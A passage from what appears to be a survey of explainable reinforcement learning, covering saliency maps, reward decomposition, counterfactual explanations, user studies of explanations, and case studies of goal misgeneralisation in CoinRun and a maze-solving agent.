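They report no correlation for blur maps either, but their figures for recorded play are all negative, from −0.19 to −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. When they moved the enemies, three of the five correlations were almost zero and the other two were about 0.13 and −0.13. An observer who noticed the pattern in the recorded games would therefore probably have been wrong to conclude that distance caused it.

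Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it by themselves. Greydanus and colleagues had already explored agents with them in Ms Pac-Man. Several half-trained agents seemed to ignore the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

### Maps of the chosen action

Other researchers tried to improve the maps. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Explain Your Move* that existing methods highlight features that have little to do with the action in question. In one of their chess positions, White's best move uses a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this move, but removing the queen lowers the value of every white move, so earlier methods marked it as important. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different bishop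 move, so a method that adds up changes across all moves also marks the pawn as important.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′)

It then removes a feature and measures Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share. A second quantity, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the shares of the remaining actions, among themselves, before and after the removal. The final score is high only if Δp is large and D is small:

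K = 1 / (1 + D) and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three moves have action values of 2, 1 and 0, and the program chooses the first. The table compares the methods for three pieces. In the blur formula, the action values replace the network's raw scores.

| Piece removed | New values | Sum over all actions (Greydanus) | Chosen action only (Iyer) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
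| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA gives the queen no credit and ranks the knight first, whereas the sum over all actions ranks the pawn first. SARFA still gives the pawn a fairly high score, because improving another move reduces the chosen move's share. The correction for D lowers the pawn's score only from 0.59 to 0.48.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces. SARFA matched the players' choices better than the two earlier methods did. This shows agreement with human experts but not fidelity, since a program might find the right move for reasons that no expert would mention. SARFA also can't show that an empty square was important, because it only removes pieces, and it can miss features that matter only together, because it examines one feature at a time.

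SARFA also does not solve the problem that Atrey and colleagues raised. It can show more precisely which pixels affected a choice, but not whether the agent treats them as a tunnel, an enemy or just a bright patch in a familiar place.

### A benchmark for fidelity

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that alter the input, including SARFA and the blur method, using 1,000 screens from each of four games.

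Their first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change a lot, because random weights no longer contain what the agent learned. The blur map changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference to this result, but measuring only the chosen action made the map far more sensitive to the weights. The problem was therefore adding up the changes across all actions, as Puri and colleagues had argued.

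The second test starts with a completely blacked-out or scrambled screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, in the order of importance given by the map. If the order is right, the network's output should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured both the action value and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the state's overall value. These are average scores for Ms Pac-Man, where higher is better:

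| Map | Action value, black | Advantage, black | Action value, scrambled | Advantage, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Random masks (RISE) | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

On blacked-out screens, the black-square method was best for the action value and SARFA was best for the advantage. On scrambled screens, both did worse than a random map. The scores also varied widely between screens, often by more than their average, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

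The way each method hides pixels explains much of this. When Huber and colleagues made the first map with grey squares instead of black ones, its score in the third column rose to 2.98. When SARFA used a blur, its score in the fourth column rose to 1.12. But with these changes, both maps scored only about as well as a random map on blacked-out screens. A good score may therefore show mainly that the map and the test alter the picture in similar ways.

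The first two columns also differ because an action value reflects how good the whole situation is as well as how good the action is. The same distinction between a forecast and a choice complicates Shapley values. The game's displayed score is a good clue to the situation, and most of the methods regularly highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the blur method to a hidden layer of the network instead of its output. It also uses SmoothGrad, which reduces noise in a gradient map by averaging over slightly altered copies of the screen (20 here). Maps of a hidden layer can show what the network responds to, but they can't show which action a pixel counted towards. Randomising the output layer wouldn't change these maps, because that layer isn't used to calculate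 them.

### Separate values for separate rewards

A saliency map identifies parts of the input, but a user may want to know what the agent expects to gain. Reward decomposition, which surveys have struggled to classify, shows this by giving each kind of reward its own action value. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues developed it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

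Suppose a spacecraft is about to land and can either fire its main engine or do nothing. With invented numbers, the agent's forecasts might be:

| Kind of reward | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −4 | −11 | +7 |
| Landing bonus | 60 | 54 | +6 |
| Speed penalty | −5 | −7 | +2 |
| Fuel cost | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| Closeness to the pad | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Total | 49 | 45 | +4 |

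The agent fires the engine because 49 is more than 45. With many kinds of reward, a full table can overwhelm the reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the shortest list of reasons that justifies the choice. The disadvantages of firing add up to 11. The largest advantage, 7, doesn't outweigh them, but the two largest add up to 13, so the list contains the lower crash risk and the better chance of a landing bonus.

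The method then shows why both reasons are necessary. Without the smaller one, the listed advantages would total only 7, less than the disadvantage of 8 from fuel alone. The final explanation is that firing the engine uses more fuel, but the lower crash risk and higher expected bonus outweigh this.

These numbers are useful only if they all describe the same future. An earlier method, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), trains each component as if the agent cared about nothing else:

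Q_c(s, a) ← r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

Here c is one kind of reward, and the arrow means that the estimate moves towards the value on the right. Each component assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for that component, so the fuel forecast might assume that the engine stays off while the landing forecast assumes that it fires. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total and use it for every component:

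Q_c(s, a) ← r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

"Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition" proves that its method's values, when stored in a table, converge to the correct ones under the usual conditions for Q-learning. It also tests versions with neural networks in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, where the true value of each reward component can be calculated. The method's errors fell to nearly zero, while those of Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) stayed large.

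HRA's agent also kept walking into a wall when it stood directly below the treasure, instead of going up. The components showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so the gold component gave a higher value to any move that left time to fetch gold later. The treasure component was calculated as if the agent would still take the treasure later. The total therefore included both rewards, although the agent was collecting neither.

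In a simulated moon landing, the components revealed two further problems. The successful agents based their decisions almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even near the ground. HRA's agent also predicted large positive totals for components that contained only penalties, although penalties cannot add up to a positive total. This error would probably not have been visible in a single combined value. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced it to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights.

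*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together, and uses it to find faults while designing agents. The components still don't show when each reward will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this by explaining an action through the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it. Neither approach shows which features of the current screen produced the forecasts.

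### What would have to differ for another action?

A counterfactual state is a slightly altered situation in which the agent would act differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders in which the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if one enemy were missing. The user learns that this enemy affected the choice and, unlike with a saliency map, what the agent would have done without it.

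Changing pixels at random until the action changes would mostly produce visual noise. Olson and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to draw plausible screens:

1. An encoder compresses a screen into a short list of numbers. A generator redraws the screen from this list and the agent's action probabilities.
2. Another network tries to guess the action probabilities from the list alone. Training rewards the encoder for preventing this, so the list loses the details that affect the action. The generator must then infer those details from the action probabilities.
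3. A search starts from the agent's own internal summary of the screen and finds the nearest summary that would lead to the new action.
4. The generator redraws the original screen with the action probabilities that belong to the new summary.

The search in step 3 only checks how the agent responds to the new summary, so an analyst should also show the agent the finished picture and confirm that it chooses the new action.

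*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) offers a simpler procedure. As Gajcin and Dusparic describe it, the method groups screens by the action the agent takes in them. It then trains one network to turn a screen from one group into a similar screen from another, while a second network learns to distinguish the generated screens from real ones. This requires only a record of what the agent does, whereas the method of Olson and colleagues requires access to the inside of the agent's network.

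### Small changes that play can't produce

A counterfactual can look realistic and still describe a situation that the agent can't reach from its current one. Gajcin and Dusparic show this with chess. They asked in what position a certain move would be best, and an algorithm designed for supervised learning returned a position very similar to the original. But no sequence of legal moves leads from the original position to the one the algorithm returned.

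In chess, moving a pawn back one square changes the position very little, and the result may be an ordinary position, but pawns never move backwards. Methods that measure only how much the input changed would still rate this as an excellent counterfactual. In the Space Invaders example, the agent could remove the enemy by shooting it, but the other enemies would have moved by then, so the exact screen in the explanation might never occur.

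How much it matters whether a position can be reached depends on the user's question. Someone who wants to know what the agent's choice depends on can learn from an unreachable position, as long as the agent responds to it sensibly, but someone who wants advice needs a position they can reach. Gajcin and Dusparic give an example from the strategy game StarCraft. If a player asks why the program didn't attack, a useful answer is that it would first have to build an army, which the game allows.

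They propose measuring the distance between two states partly by the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. Searching every possible state for the shortest route would take too much computation in a large game, so a program would have to estimate the route's length. Chance is another difficulty, because the recommended actions may not always lead to the intended state.

Advice can also be impossible to follow outside reinforcement learning. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can't become younger. In such cases, someone has to tell the program which features can't change. In a game, the rules already determine what is possible, so a program can use them to exclude advice that can't be followed.

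Gajcin and Dusparic also want counterfactuals to cover more than the current screen. A passenger in a self-driving taxi may wonder why it is taking a detour. The most helpful answer might be that the taxi is on its way to collect someone else and would otherwise have taken the direct route. This counterfactual changes the agent's goal but not the road. It is hard to find in recordings of the agent's behaviour, because if the agent follows one goal in a given situation, the recordings don't show what it would do there with another.

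### Failures shared with image classifiers

Many problems with saliency maps are unrelated to acting over time. Huber and colleagues cite two earlier studies of image classifiers in which some maps barely depended on what the network had learned, and a third study in which tests that cover or uncover pixels were unreliable and sensitive to how the pixels were hidden. A blacked-out patch is as unnatural in a photograph as in a game. A formula that adds up changes across all outputs would be just as unspecific for a classifier with many categories.

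Classifiers can also confuse an object with its location or background. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a map that highlights the area around the cow could reflect a response to the cow or to the grass. An analyst can test this with a photograph of a cow on a beach. An agent, however, generates its own examples, so if it always digs its tunnel on the same side, no recording of its games will contain a tunnel on the other side. To test whether the agent responds to the tunnel or to its location, an analyst has to change the game, as Atrey and colleagues did.

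Other failures arise because actions and rewards come in sequence. Unlike a classifier's score for "fox", an action value forecasts the rewards that follow, so it combines the quality of the situation with the quality of the action. HRA could count rewards from incompatible futures only because those rewards had not been received yet.

Acting over time also makes it easy to read a plan into a series of saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues described a Space Invaders agent as tracking an alien, aiming at it and then anticipating the reward, because the bright areas appeared in that order. But each map covers a single frame, and the network might produce the same sequence by reacting to each screen as it appears. To test for a plan, an experimenter could move the alien after the agent has supposedly chosen it as a target and see whether the agent follows it or shoots at another.

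## Studies with human users

An explanation can describe an agent faithfully and still be useless to the person reading it, so researchers have to test whether explanations help people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study. In existing studies, people predict an agent's next move, name its goal, describe its strategy or choose the better of two agents.

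### Summaries made of short clips

Someone deciding whether to rely on a self-driving car could watch hours of its driving, but most of the footage would be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a program that picks out the moments worth watching. It runs the agent through simulated episodes and gives each state an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER uses the same gap between the best and worst action values as a weight. A turn in a city gets a low weight if taking the next turn instead leads to a similar arrival time. A motorway exit gets a higher weight because missing it can cause a long delay.

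Suppose the summary has room for two clips and the car meets four situations, with invented values:

| Situation, in order | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Turn in a city street | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| Second motorway exit | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| Roadworks in a city street | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The program adds the first two situations because the summary has room for them. The second exit scores 18, so it replaces the city turn, which has the lowest score in the summary. The roadworks score 15, less than either clip now in the summary, so the program leaves them out. The viewer therefore sees two motorway exits and no driving in town.

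Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids such repetition by comparing each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping whichever scores higher. The second exit is left out because it scores 18 and the first scores 20. The roadworks, with a score of 15, replace the city turn, which scores 1. The viewer therefore sees one exit and the roadworks.

The HIGHLIGHTS experiments used three Ms Pac-Man agents that had trained for different numbers of games. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games. People chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips or the first clips of play. In the second, 48 people saw clips from either version of HIGHLIGHTS or random ones. Both versions led to significantly better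 choices than the alternatives, and the second version did better than the first.

### Clips against heat maps

A summary is a global explanation, although it shows only samples of the policy, and a saliency map is a local one. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested the two together in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), the most direct comparison of global and local explanations so far. They recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups watched random clips and two watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. In each pair, one group also saw a saliency map overlaid on the video in green.

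They first had to change the importance score. Their version of Ms Pac-Man had nine actions, some nearly interchangeable, and the agents hardly ever tried certain ones. The lowest action value could therefore be arbitrary, so they measured the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. This can change which states count as important. In the four-square world, the top row no longer scores higher than the bottom row, because the new gap is 1 in every square.

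The three agents differed in their rewards. One earned the normal game score, another earned points only for power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents.

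| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with heat maps | HIGHLIGHTS clips | HIGHLIGHTS clips with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the first task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

People who saw only random clips chose the better agent about as often as they would have by guessing, which is half the time. Well-chosen clips significantly raised the object score with or without heat maps, and significantly improved the choice of agent when there were no heat maps.

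Heat maps had no significant effect on any measure. Two improvements came close to significance, one in the choice of agent among people who saw random clips (p = 0.062) and one in the written descriptions among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips (p = 0.088). But Huber and colleagues ran nine such tests, and if the maps had no effect, about one would still fall below 0.1 by chance.

The written answers suggest that people learned different things from the two kinds of explanation. Those who saw heat maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, and those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips more often identified the agents' goals. Some participants misread the maps. In pilot tests, people thought an agent was good because its map lit up many areas, but the agent hadn't yet learned which areas mattered.

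These results favour well-chosen clips, but they don't settle whether global explanations are better than local ones. Every group watched clips of the agent, even those shown heat maps, because someone has to choose which states to show. The heat maps may also have been poor ones, since Huber and colleagues found in their own checks that the maps barely depended on which action the agent was considering.

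### Heat maps and reward bars

Two local explanations can also work well together. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave 124 students who had never taken an AI course heat maps, bars showing a separate forecast for each type of reward, both, or neither. The students followed an agent through 14 decisions in a small strategy game, where it had to choose a target in one of four areas of the map and attack it. They predicted the target before each decision, then saw the agent's move and their group's explanation, if any. At the end of the two-hour session, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

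Students who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and found that the bars helped (p = 0.012). The same comparison for heat maps gave a less clear result (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped people find a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when attacking enemies, because its training method included the effects of random exploratory moves. Only eight students pointed this out, and all eight had seen the bars. The separate benefit of the heat maps is less certain. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen heat maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance because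 half the students saw them.

Describing an agent well didn't clearly make people better at predicting its actions. Their success varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved during the session. Huber and colleagues reviewed this study and an earlier one by Iyer and colleagues, and report that neither found that heat maps clearly helped people predict actions.

### Answering "why not?"

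People often want to know why an agent didn't do what they expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents an action influence model to answer such questions. A designer first draws a graph of causes and effects in which each arrow belongs to an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which affects how many allied units the agent can train, and those units destroy enemy units and buildings. While the agent is learning, a program uses the agent's recorded experience to fit an equation for each effect.

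To answer "why?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the variables that bring reward. It reports the first and last links of the chain and leaves out the middle. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks:

1. The program follows the chain for the depot. The agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 allied units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings.
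2. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. These match the current situation except that there are 3 depots.
3. It discards everything the two situations share, which leaves 1 depot against 3, and adds the goal that the agent's action serves.

The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it leads to more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

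This answer comes from a model of the game rather than from the agent's network, so Madumal and colleagues checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Simple linear equations were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9 per cent of the time for a simulated two-legged robot. The designer also has to know the causal graph in advance.

### Better predictions without more trust

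Madumal and colleagues tested these answers on 120 people recruited online, with 30 in each of four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing StarCraft II. One group got no explanations, and another was told which variables an action was likely to increase. The third group could ask "why?" and "why not?" and get causal answers, and the fourth got a more detailed version of them. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

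| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

The causal group did significantly better than the first two groups. Its members averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8, compared with 4.2 for people without explanations. The more detailed version wasn't significantly better than no explanation, so the extra detail didn't help and may have made the explanations less useful.

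The explanations didn't significantly raise participants' ratings of whether the agent was predictable, reliable and safe, or of their confidence in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that this one was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, the explanations worked as they should, because understanding a weak player better gives people no reason to trust it more. Trust ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the HIGHLIGHTS experiments, people chose between two agents of known quality, which shows whether they trust the right one.

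### Experts and learned causal graphs

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removes the need for a hand-drawn causal graph. Experts still choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type, but a program learns the arrows from recorded games. For each pair of variables, it estimates how a change in one affects the other while allowing for the rest, and it draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign. A global graph covers all the recorded games, while a local one covers a single moment and gives each arrow a strength.

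Eight people with long experience of strategy games tried the system on MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. All eight correctly predicted what would happen next when they had a local graph, and four did when they could instead look back at earlier moments and see SHAP values. Each person answered different questions under the two conditions.

Four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse. If the graph made no difference, all four differences would favor it by chance one time in 16. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't design the study for statistical comparison. One of their sample questions is which allied unit an increase in enemy heavy units would affect first. A reader can look for the answer among the graph's arrows, so a correct answer may show only that the person can read the graph.

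### Which scope people prefer

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study rated the local graphs slightly higher than the global one. On a scale of 1 to 5, the local and global averages were 4.63 and 4.50 for helping them understand the agent, 4.50 and 4.00 for satisfaction, and 4.38 and 3.75 for containing enough information. But the global graph didn't show the strength or direction of each effect, and one expert wanted this information. The difference in ratings may therefore be due more to how the researchers drew the graphs than to the graphs' scope.

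*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study, found the opposite preference. In it, 82 people saw pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. For each pair, they chose the one that best helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had influenced their choice. They preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of its next action, and more information to less.

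The explanations came from a method that can compare whole courses of action. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program raises the action values of the moves the user suggested, which gives an alternative policy that follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to the original. It simulates both policies and reports in plain terms how their outcomes differ, such as landing in a trap or reaching the goal.

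van der Waa and colleagues point out that their grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed pointless. They also measured only which explanations people liked. Nobody had to predict or judge the agent, so the study can't show that explanations of strategy led to better understanding.

### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues gave people a harder task, identifying an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained Ms Pac-Man agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people recruited online picked the goal from this list, each answering four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

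| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA heat map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and only the clips led to clearly better results than that for all four goals. Much of the reward forecasts' success came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognise because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. On the other three goals, people who saw the forecasts were right about 30 per cent of the time.

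When people were shown heat maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the network needed the same parts of the screen as a human player with that goal.

The two methods that look ahead did better than the two that explain only the next action, which fits the view that explanations of agents should cover the future. However, Towers had helped develop both look-ahead methods, and naming a goal suits them. The clips also show the agent in action, so people may have recognised the goal by watching it play. A group that saw random clips, like the one in Huber and colleagues' study, would have shown how much the choice of clip contributed.

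### What people say and what they can do

People in this study were poor judges of how much they had learned. They were confident or very confident in 47 per cent of the answers they based on heat maps, but only about a quarter of those answers were right. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the clips, although the clips led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave their lowest rating to the reward forecasts, which came second in accuracy. Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations improved people's predictions without significantly raising their ratings of how well they understood.

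Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that self-reports are therefore not enough, and that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. Every measure they consider has a weakness:

- **Predicting the next action** is easy to score, but people may guess it, and it reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal.
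- **Naming the goal** covers the long term, but the researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal.
- **Naming the next subgoal** falls between the two, but nobody has an agreed definition of a subgoal.
- **Changing the situation so that the agent acts differently** tests what the agent depends on, but finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation.

Some explanations also reveal the answer, as a counterfactual would in the last of these tests. When people work alongside an agent, researchers can measure the team's score or how often its members get in each other's way, but a team may do well without using the explanations.

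Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a control group that gets no explanation, as Madumal and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues did. They add that a plain description of the agent's next action could also serve as the control. By that standard, the heat maps in the 2025 study did no better than the control. Gyevnar and Towers still consider ratings useful, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike, even if it works well.

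Qing and colleagues use "objective" for measures that involve no human feedback, such as the agent's rewards, so a method can do well on them without having helped anyone.

### Small samples, simple games and lay participants

Most of these studies could detect only large effects. With 33 people in each of two groups, a standard test has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differ by about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Heat maps could therefore have a modest benefit that Huber and colleagues missed, and causal explanations could have a modest effect on trust.

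All seven experiments used games or a grid, and three of them used Ms Pac-Man. The game's rules are easy to learn, and people can often guess a sensible move without any explanation. Users in a hospital or a power grid might know far more about the task than these participants did, and a wrong judgement would have more serious consequences than a lost bonus.

Most participants were also not the people who would use the explanations. Engineers who debug agents know what a neural network is and could spend days with a tool. Towers and colleagues' participants took a median of about 14 minutes to learn four kinds of explanation and answer all the questions, and several said they were confused. In Huber and colleagues' study, 17 of the people who chose between agents had AI training. Among them, those with heat maps picked the better agent more often than those without, but each group had only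 four or five such people. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) included seven developers of reinforcement learning models and seven end users of those models, on driving and StarCraft II tasks. This matches real use better, but the sample is very small.

### No direct comparison with supervised learning

None of these studies compares people's understanding of an agent with their understanding of a supervised model. They can show that one explanation of an agent works better than another, but not that agents are harder to explain than classifiers.

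Huber and colleagues compare heat maps for classifiers and agents indirectly, across separate studies. They cite two experiments in which heat maps helped people predict the output of an image classifier, though people were right only about 60 per cent of the time. In their own study, heat maps of agents brought no significant benefit. They suggest that people using a classifier's map only have to recognise the highlighted objects, whereas those using an agent's map must also work out how the objects affect its long-term behaviour.

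That explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in other ways. The classifier experiments used still images and asked people to predict an output. Huber and colleagues used video and asked about the agents' strategies and quality, and several participants found the moving highlights hard to follow.

A fair test would use the same screens, network design, heat-map method and pool of participants for both kinds of learning. One network could learn from labels to identify the ghost nearest to Pac-Man, and another could learn from reward to play the game. People would predict each network's output with and without heat maps. The researchers would then compare how much the heat maps improved the predictions for each network, since one network's output might be easier to guess even without them. This test would measure only how well people predict single outputs, not how well they understand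 an agent's goals.

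## Case studies of trained game agents and language models

Some researchers study one trained system closely to find out how its network works. User studies, which measure what people learn from an explanation, seldom show this. The researchers change the game or the network and check whether the agent reacts as they expected. Nearly all their explanations are post-hoc, because the system already exists. Many explain more than one decision but less than a whole policy, for example by identifying the agent's goal or plan.

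In an early study of Atari agents, *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 numbers in a network's last hidden layer for 120,000 game states. They used a program to map the states so that those with similar numbers lay close together, then coloured the map by features such as the ball's position. In Breakout, one region held the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and the agent stayed in that region until the tunnel was complete. The map is a post-hoc, global explanation that shows which situations the network represents in similar ways, but people have to guess how the network uses these representations. The paper also claimed that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how this claim could be refuted.

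### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

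The reward function was correct, so an engineer could not have found the fault by rereading it. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level.

The agent's score on the new levels would not have revealed the fault either. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin on its way, so the score does not show that the agent was seeking the coin. The agent's small lead over the baseline could come from getting stuck or dying less often.

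Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in three other games:

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line as the goal | Red line and yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
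| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

### Two goals in one agent

The CoinRun results fit the goal "go right", but they also fit the goal of reaching the wall at the end, which was always next to the coin. To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "go right".

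The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin. The coin made no detectable difference, and the estimates were highest near the end of the level. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell after it passed through. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right.

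This matters for the many methods that explain actions through value estimates. An analyst who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and wrongly predict that it would stop there. This kind of mismatch between estimates and actions can't occur in an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value, as the early Atari networks do.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that tests like these can rule out some goals, but others may still fit. They also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares how probable a run would be if the agent had some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed habits. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 99.99 per cent that an agent heading for the old location of its target had a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and then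 got lost, it gave about 7 per cent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't settle which goal the CoinRun agent was pursuing.

Retraining with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find it anywhere in it. So what the training levels had in common partly explains the agent's goal, and classifying explanations by scope or timing provides no category for that.

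### The cheese signal in the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of the maze networks from the same project. The network has 3.5 million weights, and during its training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

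The researchers first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner without examining the network's internals. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separate at some point, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent, making a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for path length, so nearby cheese attracted the agent even when it lay behind a wall. This statistical model is a post-hoc description of the policy as a whole.

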